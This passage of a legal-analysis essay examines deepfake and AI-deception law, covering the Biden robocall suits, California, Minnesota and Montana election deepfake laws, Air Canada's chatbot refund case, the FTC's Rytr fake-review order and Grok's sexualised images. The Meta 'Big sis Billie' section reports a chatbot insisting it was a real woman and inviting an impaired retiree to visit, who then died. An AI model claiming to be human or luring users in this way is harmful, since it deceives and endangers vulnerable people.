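| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (federal) | It played an artificial voice on a home line without the listener's consent | $500 |
| New Hampshire law on prerecorded political messages | It did not name who was behind it or who had paid for it | $1,000 |
| New Hampshire law on the origin of campaign calls | It impersonated Biden and displayed a false caller ID | $1,000 |
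| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) (federal) | It was an attempt to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters | None |

The $2,500 total was tripled to $7,500 because Kramer knowingly broke the telephone and election laws. All of the money was statutory damages under laws about phone calls, none of which depends on whether the person who answered believed the message. A genuine, truthful recording of Biden could also have broken the federal telephone law. Political campaigns may play recorded messages to landlines without prior consent, but they must give people a working way to opt out, and telling them to call Kathy Sullivan was plainly not one.

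This also explains how the voters met the federal requirement of a concrete injury. They said the call had interrupted them at home around dinner time and the false caller ID had hidden who was responsible. American courts have long treated intrusions on privacy as injuries. In the TransUnion case, by contrast, some people could not show a concrete injury because their mislabelled files had never left the company.

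The Voting Rights Act claim is less secure. McAuliffe held that the voters were victims of an unlawful attempt at intimidation, whatever effect it had on them. The statute expressly forbids attempts, but TransUnion also requires a real harm, and it is debatable whether an unpersuasive threat counts as one.

Whether the message was a threat is also debatable. The companies called it "misinformation" and said that misinformation alone was not unlawful. McAuliffe found two threats in it: that voting in the primary would cost people their November vote or dilute it, and that it would hurt Biden's chances of re-election. The first is a fair reading of "save your vote", since a listener might well conclude that they had only one vote to use. The second is much weaker, because campaigns constantly tell people that voting the wrong way will help the other side. If that were intimidation, much ordinary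 electioneering would be illegal.

An earlier New Hampshire case suggests that Biden would have had more trouble suing under the state's robocall law than the voters did. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court considered a suit by a political candidate named O'Brien over a robocall about him that lacked the required disclosures. He had not received the call. The court held that being its subject did not entitle him to sue, because the statute allows suits only by people injured by a violation, and he had alleged no injury. A depicted person who did not receive the call would have to show some other injury.

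### The League's costs and a missing defendant

The League had received no call, so it had to show that the robocall had injured it as an organisation. It said it had changed its voter-information website, written an alert about deceptive calls and trained its staff to track them, which took money and staff time from other work.

Two Supreme Court rulings supported different answers on whether the League had standing to sue. In 1982 the court let a housing charity sue an apartment owner who had lied to Black renters about vacancies, because the lies had impaired the charity's counselling service. In 2024 it ruled against medical associations that opposed the government's rules on an abortion drug, and held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". McAuliffe thought the League was more like the housing charity, because helping people vote was its core work and the robocall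 had directly interfered with it. He admitted that this was a close call, and in a second order the next day he wrote that the League had "plausibly (if barely)" alleged enough. Saint-Marc had earlier concluded that the League lacked standing to seek an injunction.

Kramer never answered the lawsuit, so the court entered a default judgment against him in November 2025. The League received no damages but shares in a nationwide injunction against similar calls. One clause bars Kramer from using automated election calls that make someone seem to say something they did not say, unless that person has expressly consented. Although voters won the order, this clause depends on the consent of the person depicted. If a candidate let Kramer clone their voice to mislead voters, only the order's other clauses, on coercion, caller ID and disclosure, could stop him.

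Kramer's default limits the ruling's value to later cases, though Free Speech For People, an advocacy group that represented the plaintiffs, calls the ruling important precedent. A defendant who defaults concedes the facts in the complaint, so nobody tested whether the calls were threatening or what they had cost the League. Saint-Marc also assumed "without deciding" that private citizens can enforce section 11(b). Federal courts have disagreed on that question, and the Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), an outside group, had filed a brief opposing judgment against Kramer on the section 11(b) claim. McAuliffe's ruling of March 2025 will be more useful to future plaintiffs, because two companies argued the other side, but it decided only that the claims were plausible.

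Those companies later settled. In the court's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the call could intimidate voters and agreed that their staff would listen to each recorded message before sending it. This screening may protect more voters than the damages will. Kramer has said he will not pay the three voters, according to the Insurance Journal. He said he had not responded to the suit because he had already won his criminal trial, but the court had recorded his default in August 2024, ten months before the verdict in that trial.

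### The fine and the acquittal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The fine was for sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud and cause harm, so it was based more on the use of Sullivan's number than on the imitation of Biden's voice. It comes to about $626 a call, and any money collected goes to the government. Kramer has refused to pay this too. Lingo, which had not checked the caller's right to use Sullivan's number before vouching for it, agreed to pay $1 million.

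If each of the 9,581 calls had led to a $7,500 award, Kramer would have owed about $72 million, twelve times the fine. Only three recipients sued, so he owed them $22,500. Statutory damages can make a small injury worth suing over, but the total depends on how many people sue.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI, calling it "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. On the impersonation charges, they pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

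Juries do not explain their verdicts, so the acquittal does not show that the jurors thought the calls harmless. They may have accepted the narrow points about Biden's candidacy or had a reasonable doubt about Kramer's intentions. The civil case concerned different laws and required only that the claims be more likely true than not. Still, the jury acquitted Kramer of impersonating a candidate, the charge that most closely described what he had done with Biden's voice.

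### California's laws and the Harris parody

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, that used an AI-generated voice to make Kamala Harris, then running for president, appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it on X and on 17 September signed two election deepfake bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute sued within minutes, according to their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and other challengers also sued later.

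AB 2839 applied to people who distributed "materially deceptive" election content, meaning digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It covered fakes reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials or voting equipment likely to undermine confidence in the result. Any recipient of a fake could ask a court to stop its distribution and could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it. Parody was allowed if it carried a disclaimer, but the required text was so large that it would have filled the screen on many videos.

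AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content and then to remove or label it, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for several challengers. Judge John Mendez ruled on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 overrode the law because the law made platforms responsible for what their users posted. He did not rule on the free-speech objections. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California agreed not to enforce the law against online services unless an appeal succeeded. The state appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026.

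In the same court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), issued on 29 August, Mendez held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A law that restricts political speech because of its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling reason for it and use the least restrictive means available. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling reason, and cited the Biden robocall as an example of the danger, but he thought California had banned far too much.

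One problem was that the law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate or weakened confidence in an election, so a deepfake that made a candidate look heroic was legal. Another was that nobody could reliably predict which fakes would hurt a candidate. Mendez imagined a satirical video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. California had earlier argued that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for real, yet when Mendez asked whether AB 2839 covered it, the state's lawyer took no position. Mendez also wrote that the disclaimer "would kill the joke".

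The judge's order protects only the people and companies that sued. Others would have to bring their own challenge, although they could rely on his reasoning. In their March 2026 brief, the challengers treat California's appeal as concerning only AB 2655.

### Alvarez and the limits on punishing falsehood

Mendez bases much of his reasoning on United States v. Alvarez, a 2012 Supreme Court decision. Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member who had never served in the military, said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, America's highest military decoration. A federal law made his lie a crime, and the court struck down that law by six votes to three.

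Four of the six justices held that speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The government can punish defamation, fraud and perjury because those lies also cause a legally recognised harm. The other two agreed on narrower grounds, and observed that laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims. Even the dissenters warned against letting the government punish false statements about history, science and other matters of public concern. In 2013, Congress replaced the law with one that applies only if the liar is trying to gain money, property or another tangible benefit, which makes it much more like a fraud law.

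California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud, but the law lacked the main limits on both. A reasonable likelihood of harm was enough, the harm could be to a candidate's electoral prospects instead of their reputation, and the law applied even if nobody had relied on the fake or lost anything because of it. Mendez thought the law departed most from defamation and fraud in who could sue. The harm that triggered it was often to the candidate, but any recipient of the fake could bring a case.

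AB 2839 allowed many more people to go to court than defamation or fraud law does. Suppose 100,000 people see a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, 2,000 believe it and 100 change their votes. The candidate could sue for defamation, but the 100 voters could not sue for fraud because they lost no money. Under AB 2839, all 100,000 viewers could have asked a court for an order, including the candidate's opponents and the 98,000 people who recognised the fake.

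Consumer law already protects audiences in roughly the way California wanted to, since the FTC does not have to prove that an ad fooled anyone. This is constitutional because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. But it gives political speech its strongest protection, partly because a government that can punish misleading claims about candidates can use that power against its critics. Lawmakers therefore cannot simply extend a rule that works well for lipedema cream ads to campaign videos.

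A deepfake law is easier to defend when it protects a particular person from a particular injury. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case for its law on AI-generated intimate images than California had for its election law, which had restricted protected political speech. An intimate fake also has an identifiable victim, whose complaint does not depend on anyone's opinion of a candidate.

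### Why the robocall laws are easier to defend

Under Alvarez, the New Hampshire voters look like weak plaintiffs, since they were members of the audience and did not even form a false belief. The laws they sued under hold up better than AB 2839 because they do not treat the false belief as the injury. The federal telephone law protects people from unwanted artificial voices in their homes. The New Hampshire laws require callers to say who is paying and forbid them to disguise where a call comes from. Section 11(b) protects people from threats that might stop them from voting. An audience can have injuries of its own, so protecting the audience rather than the person depicted does not by itself make a law unconstitutional.

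Of the four, New Hampshire's ban on misrepresenting a call's origin comes closest to punishing falsehood itself, but it covers a narrow kind of lie. A court can usually establish who placed a call and which number it displayed without judging a political claim.

In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception in the federal telephone law for calls collecting government debts, because the exception favoured one subject over others. It left the general ban on robocalls to mobile phones in place. A telephone rule therefore seems safer from a free-speech challenge the less it depends on what the caller says. The New Hampshire case adds little on this point, since McAuliffe ruled on standing and on the wording of the statutes, and Kramer raised no defence.

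These laws also leave gaps. If Kramer had displayed his own number, announced that he had paid for the call and offered a working opt-out, most of the voters' claims under the telephone laws would probably have failed, even with the same cloned voice and script. If he had posted the recording on social media instead, the telephone laws would not have applied. That would have left only the Voting Rights Act, which private citizens may not be able to enforce.

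### Minnesota and the missing label

Minnesota took a different approach from California, passing a criminal law in 2023. According to the excerpt in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), the law applies to people who spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election when they know, or reasonably should know, that it is fake. The person depicted must not have consented, and the person spreading the deepfake must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment extended the ban to the period before party nominating conventions and disqualified convicted candidates from office, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

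Minnesota's law allows a deepfake if the person depicted consents to it, while California's AB 2839 required even candidates who made deepfakes of themselves to attach a disclaimer for the audience's benefit. A politician who secretly commissioned a fake inflammatory recording of himself, as in de Ruiter's example, would not break the Minnesota law, however many voters he misled.

Kohls also challenged this law, joined by Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his Harris video. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) refused to suspend it, finding that only Franson had standing and that she had not shown irreparable harm. Kohls's lawyers noted that the state attorney general had submitted an expert declaration containing AI hallucinations.

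In February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to block Minnesota's political deepfake ban in *Kohls v. Ellison*, in an opinion by Chief Judge Colloton (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency. Kohls lost because the judges held that the law did not cover his video, since its title included the word "parody".

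In a petition asking the full court to rehear the case, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word appears in the title, not in the video itself, and that the statute makes no exception for accompanying text. The objection is serious because titles are easily lost when people share a video. Someone who downloaded Kohls's advertisement and reposted it without the title might be committing a crime by sharing the same footage. But the judges sensibly considered what the audience would see, much as courts do when they apply the reasonable-reader test in defamation cases. Their ruling also let them avoid deciding whether Minnesota may ban political parody.

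The appeals court did not decide whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. In a separate challenge, a judge denied X Corp. an early ruling because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). Minnesota's law has therefore lasted longer than California's mainly because of who challenged it and when.

In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's election deepfake law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Like AB 2839, it burdened attacks but not praise. A general duty to label all synthetic media would avoid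 that imbalance, though it would still force people to add words to their own political speech. AI companies can avoid the issue by refusing to depict politicians, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private firms.

### The states' best reply

The states can argue that a deepfake differs from Alvarez's lie because it is forged evidence. Alvarez spoke as himself, and his listeners could decide how far to trust him. The New Hampshire voters heard what sounded like Biden, so anyone who trusted Biden had a reason to trust the message. Laws against impersonating government officials are constitutional for a similar reason, and the Alvarez decision left them in place. An outside group supporting California made this comparison but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

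Timing also favours the states. Mendez pointed out that candidates can already sue for defamation, but Walters's suit against OpenAI took about two years, and he lost. A candidate defamed by a deepfake on the Sunday before an election needs help by Tuesday, and damages two years later will not change who won. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to correct. Mendez gave more weight to evidence about Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced corrections, and the chatbot Grok, which the challengers' expert described as solutions already in use. These may help with a public video, but they would have done little for someone who answered a landline on Sunday evening and heard a recording that nobody else in the room could check.

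Requiring an identified victim also leaves out what may be the most serious harm. Suppose a fake message keeps 600 of a candidate's supporters at home and the candidate loses by 500 votes. The message changed the result, but the candidate would struggle to prove it because the 600 are scattered and some may not know the message was fake. Those voters have lost something important, though not money. Public officials are better placed than any individual to act on such a harm, so states want laws that do not depend on a victim coming forward.

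This is a good argument for some election deepfake law, but not for AB 2839. A state could limit its law to realistic fakes that someone knowingly passes off as genuine, and could let the candidate depicted seek a quick court order. Such a law would drop AB 2839's screen-filling disclaimers and its provision letting any recipient sue. Even then, a judge would have to decide within days whether to suppress political speech, and a mistaken order could block a genuine recording just before people vote.

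Mendez also suggested narrowing the law to false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, or to demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. Both options protect the audience, and neither requires a depicted person. But the second might not cover the Biden robocall. The recording gave the correct day of the primary and never said outright that voting in it would prevent people from voting in November. McAuliffe found that meaning in the phrase "save your vote", and a defendant who contested the case could argue that the message was only bad advice.

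## Deception with nobody depicted: Air Canada's chatbot and the Rytr order

A false message about when or how to vote, a false statement about a refund, a fake product review or a chatbot's claim to be human can harm its audience without depicting anyone. Only the audience then has a complaint, which depends on the law of misrepresentation and consumer deception. That law works best when the seller made the false statement.

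### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not give the discount after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund on 17 November. Moffatt was still emailing the airline in February, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

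Moffatt took the dispute, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots, and did not explain why. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada did not itself argue that the chatbot was a legal person, though people often say it did. Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from the chatbot.

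The claim was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show a duty of care, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss. The duty was easy to show because Moffatt was a customer. Air Canada's best point against reasonable reliance was that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct rule. Rivers asked why a customer should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a company's website against another. In Walters's case against OpenAI, by contrast, the judge counted it in the company's favour that the reader could check the output. The difference makes sense, because an airline knows its own refund policy and its customers have nowhere better to ask.

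Walters also lost because he could not prove that OpenAI had been careless, whereas Moffatt proved carelessness with little more than a screenshot. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked or what it had done to keep the answers accurate. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month, so the chatbot may have been an older kind that returned prewritten answers, which an employee could have corrected in minutes. A company whose chatbot generates its replies could argue that it cannot foresee every mistake, but it could still check the replies against its published policy, much as the Munich court expected Google to check its summaries against the pages they summarised.

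Rivers based the damages on a phone call in which an Air Canada representative told Moffatt that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The airline offered no other figure, so Rivers accepted this one and added the charges and taxes that Moffatt would have paid anyway. The table shows the calculation in Canadian dollars.

| | Outbound, as paid | Outbound, discounted | Return, as paid | Return, discounted |
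|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 695.00 | 380.00 | 681.00 | 380.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 62.12 | 67.12 | 67.12 |
| Sales tax | 37.86 | 22.11 | 97.26 | 58.13 |
| Total | 794.98 | 464.23 | 845.38 | 505.25 |

The two differences add up to $670.88, but Rivers awarded $650.88 because he made two $10 errors. He put the discounted outbound ticket at $474.23 and the total Moffatt paid at $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36. With $36.14 in interest and the $125 tribunal fee, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

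The award put Moffatt in roughly the financial position Moffatt would have been in with accurate advice. If the chatbot had stated the rule correctly, Moffatt could have asked for the discount before flying. The decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning covers only companies whose chatbots misinform their own customers.

### Big sis Billie

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retiree from New Jersey, packed a suitcase to go to New York and meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot with which he had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reported that the chatbot's messages had repeatedly assured him that Billie was real, invited him to an apartment and given him an address. One message read "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!", according to Mothership's *Man, 76, falls & dies while trying to meet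 flirty AI chatbot* (2025).

Bue had cognitive impairments, and his daughter pleaded with him to stay at home. He fell in a car park on his way to the train, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta had created an earlier version of Billie with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, and Billie looked like her with darker hair. Meta would not discuss Bue's death, but IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be". That would be a reasonable answer to a complaint from Jenner, but nothing in the reports suggests that Bue thought he was going to meet her. He mistakenly believed that Billie was a living woman waiting at the address, and that belief would have been just as dangerous if the character had looked like nobody in particular.

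Bue's family could bring several claims over that false belief, though none fits easily. Fraud requires a knowing lie, and it would be hard to show that anyone at Meta knew what the chatbot was telling Bue. Negligent misrepresentation of the kind Moffatt proved covers financial loss, but in many American states someone who carelessly gives false information can also be liable for physical injuries to a person who reasonably acts on it. The family could say that Meta was careless to release a chatbot that would claim to be human and give out an address. Meta would probably reply that it was unreasonable to believe the messages, and that Bue fell because he was hurrying through a car park in the dark. The family could also argue that Meta had designed a dangerous product, without having to show that his belief was reasonable.

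Bue's daughter, Julie Wongbandue, objected most to the invitation. She told Reuters she could understand a company trying to hold a user's attention, perhaps to sell something. "But for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane," she said (quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*). If the chatbot had claimed to be human but never suggested a visit, Bue would still have been deceived, but he would probably have stayed at home. If it had told him it was software but still given him an address and asked him to come, he might have gone anyway, because he was confused.

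In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University worried that policymakers would focus on age checks for children, when anyone who is lonely may be vulnerable to an AI companion with no needs of its own.

### The FTC's test, applied to a refund and a chatbot

American consumer law avoids some of these difficulties because the FTC does not have to prove carelessness or intent. Under the FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use a product. The agency treats injury from such a claim as likely, since some people would have chosen differently had they known the truth.

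The FTC has no power over airlines, but suppose an American hotel chain's chatbot promised the same kind of refund. The statement would be false, and guests would have no reason to doubt it. The FTC presumes that claims about cost are material. A link to the correct policy would be a weak defence because, under the 1983 statement, accurate text may not correct a false headline and fine print may not correct a misleading claim. A company that first attracts a customer by deception can break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. The hotel's efforts to make its chatbot accurate would not matter.

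Bue's case is harder. "I'm REAL" is an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material, and someone who knew that Billie was software might well have stopped replying. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The main difficulty is whether it was reasonable to believe the claim. The FTC does not hold companies liable for every outlandish misunderstanding, and gives the example of a customer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Meta could say that most adults know a character in its app is not a woman with an apartment.

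That comparison is unfair to Bue, who believed what the messages told him, whereas the customer drew a mistaken conclusion from a harmless name. Under the 1983 statement, when a company aims a practice at a vulnerable group such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC judges it by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. Meta did not aim Billie at people with cognitive impairments, so it is unclear whether that standard would apply. The rule was written for advertisers and does not deal well with general-purpose chatbots, which reach vulnerable people without anyone targeting them.

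### Rytr's reviews

Unlike Air Canada and Meta, which ran the chatbots that misled people, Rytr, a small company based in Delaware, sold software that other people could use to mislead. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited amounts of 43 kinds of text, including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, customer reviews. The FTC's 2024 *Complaint* describes how, when a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software produced a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

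Neither the owner nor the dog existed. If a shampoo seller posted that review, it would easily meet the FTC's test, since shoppers would take it for a real customer's experience and claims about how well a product works are material. No depicted person would have a complaint. (The software also offered a "critical" tone, and a fake bad review of a named competitor could be defamatory.)

Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A subscriber with a business email address generated thousands for a business of the same name. The FTC alleged that the feature had little or no legitimate use and would flood the market with fake reviews, causing shoppers to waste money and honest businesses to lose sales.

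Rytr had not told shoppers anything itself, so the FTC relied on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that gives others the means to deceive the public breaks the law too. The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing manufacturer that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false, but the court held that the manufacturer had given them the means to defraud their customers. The FTC also accused Rytr of an unfair practice, one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

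Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned it for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature. It paid nothing and could keep selling its other writing tools.

### Liability for what users might do

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, because people can use them to write false advertisements. He accepted that the FTC can ban a product with no reasonable use except deception, and that it can act against a supplier who knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. In 1963, for example, a court held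 a watch company liable for licensing its famous name to a firm it knew was using the name to mislead buyers. Ferguson thought neither principle applied to Rytr, since an honest customer could use the feature to draft an honest review.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that a dog owner who read the shampoo draft might remember that the pet's shedding had actually increased and correct the review, making it more useful to other shoppers than one written without help. She also noted that the software offered up to three versions of each draft, which suggested that users were supposed to choose and edit. Her strongest objection was that the FTC had not shown that anyone had posted any of the reviews.

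Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported the order. It responded to the case of the dog owner by arguing that shoppers have no reason to pay for a tool to write their own honest reviews. Rytr aimed its marketing at companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. The group also thought it mattered that customers could generate a review without entering anything about their experience of the product.

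By the end of 2025, Ferguson was the FTC's chairman. The White House had told the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and on 22 December the FTC set aside the Rytr order, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The vote was 2–0, and Rytr agreed. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners considered three kinds of supplier that have been liable in the past: those who provide deceptive marketing material, those who sell something inherently deceptive, and those who know or have reason to know that a customer will break the law. They concluded that the 2024 complaint described none of these.

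They were right about the gap in the evidence. Even a likelihood of deception requires an audience, and a review that never leaves a subscriber's account has none. Benn and Kirkpatrick hold that a deepfake can wrong the person it depicts even if nobody else ever sees it, though this is disputed. Their argument can't be extended to shoppers who never saw a review.

Their claim that the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses is less convincing. The paragraph they cite states only that the software generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which would be at least as useful to someone writing fake reviews.

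Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr could also see what its customers were writing. One account had generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies, far more than anyone could write from experience. The FTC could have argued that this gave Rytr reason to know that the reviews were fake. It would then have had to find some of them online and show that Rytr ignored the warning signs. The order could have required limits on volume or checks on suspicious accounts, and the dog owner could still have used the feature. Such a case would satisfy Ferguson's own standard, but the majority instead argued that the feature had almost no honest use.

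A ban on dedicated review tools would have achieved little, because any general-purpose chatbot can write a fake review. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 addresses the problem more directly by prohibiting businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones. No court examined the Rytr case when the FTC brought it or when the agency abandoned it, so the limits of a toolmaker's liability remain largely untested. The investors in Bouck v. Meta came closer to testing those limits, with evidence that the scam advertisements had run and that people had lost money.

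The FTC has been more willing to hold AI companies responsible for misleading their own users. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) sought comments on a proposed policy under which a company could break the law by steering its model's answers towards undisclosed ideological goals. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), the argument is that AI companies' marketing has led customers to expect the most reliable answer possible, so secretly steering a model away from a correct answer could make that promise false. This is consistent with the Rytr decision, because the company would be answering for its own promise. The policy could be difficult to apply, however, because people often disagree about which answers are ideological and which are correct.

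### Impersonated agencies and imaginary nurses

The FTC's rule against impersonating government bodies and businesses, or falsely claiming a connection with one, exists to protect the people deceived. A scammer who phones people as "the Social Security Administration" mainly harms those who pay. The impersonated agency or business does not have to complain for the rule to apply, and the rule gives it no damages. A company that wants compensation for misuse of its name has to bring its own claim, usually under trademark law.

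Impersonating an ordinary person to take someone's money is already deceptive under the FTC's general test. The proposed extension to individuals would matter mainly because the agency can obtain refunds and civil penalties more easily when someone breaks a specific rule. A scammer who cloned a grandson's voice would then face the same consequences as one who pretended to be from a bank.

The FTC also considered applying the rule to toolmakers. Its first draft, published in 2022, would have covered anyone who provided the means for impersonation. Many commenters warned that this could make companies liable for misuse they knew nothing about, so the agency dropped the provision. In early 2024 it proposed a narrower version, limited to suppliers who know or have reason to know that someone will use their goods or services for impersonation. A voice-cloning company would not be liable just because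 one customer turned out to be a scammer, but it might be if it kept serving an account that generated hundreds of calls purporting to come from a fraud department. Ferguson cited this history in his Rytr dissent as proof that the FTC accepted that liability should require knowledge.

The narrower version was part of the same proposal as the extension to individuals, so the FTC had apparently not adopted it by July 2026 either.

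California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems and their advertising from using terms, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. The law does not require the impersonation of a real person or institution, so a chatbot that introduces itself as "Nurse Kelly, RN" could violate it even if no such nurse exists. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law, and each prohibited use is a separate violation.

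The falsehood is about who is giving the advice, and the advice itself may be sound. A patient who believes it came from a nurse may still be worse off, since they might skip an appointment or assume that someone is monitoring their symptoms. AB 489 might cover some of the invented doctors on YouTube if California had jurisdiction over the people behind the videos, but it would not have covered Billie, who claimed to be human but did not claim to be a nurse.

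### Refunds, penalties and six-dollar losses

Moffatt's claim was worth bringing because the loss was large enough and the tribunal was cheap. If fake reviews persuade 40,000 people to each pay $6 too much for dog shampoo, the seller gains $240,000. But no buyer would pay even a $125 filing fee to recover $6, and most would never discover that the reviews were fake. A class action could combine the claims, but the seller might object that some buyers never read the reviews. Combining claims is harder with a chatbot, because each customer may have received a different answer.

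A regulator can act for all 40,000 at once, but it cannot always get their money back. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not obtain refunds through its usual route to federal court. Unless a company settles, the agency now generally has to show that the company broke a specific rule or go through a slower, two-stage process. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, but they go to the government and usually also require a rule violation or an earlier order.

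Settlements can still provide refunds. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, another company in the FTC's 2024 group of AI cases agreed to a settlement that returned $193,000 to consumers. That company was apparently DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Ferguson supported the action against DoNotPay because the company had misled its own customers. Refunds were possible in that case because the company knew who had paid it. Rytr could have refunded its subscribers, but the FTC suspected them of deceiving others, and neither Rytr nor the agency had a list of shoppers who had relied on the reviews.

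An order to stop avoids these calculations, but it protects only future customers. Disclosure is cheaper and can prevent the loss, provided that people notice and understand it. Since January 2026, another California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, which makes small claims more worthwhile. But the duty depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so a company could argue that it owed no notice to a user like Bue because most people would have known that Billie was not real.

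## Grok's sexualised images: a depicted person harmed and nobody deceived

A clear reminder that Billie was software might have kept Bue at home, but a reminder that a sexual image is AI-made helps the person in it much less. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X told Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most viewers could see that Grok had made the images. Several of the people depicted have sued anyway, and most of what they allege would be just as true if nobody had mistaken the images for real photographs.

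### What Grok posted, and how much

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January for a woman suing as Jane Doe, describes how xAI expanded Grok's image features. In August 2025 the company launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. On 24 December it began letting every X user edit pictures by tagging Grok in a post. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. In the first week of January users made more explicit requests, for transparent clothing and sexual poses.

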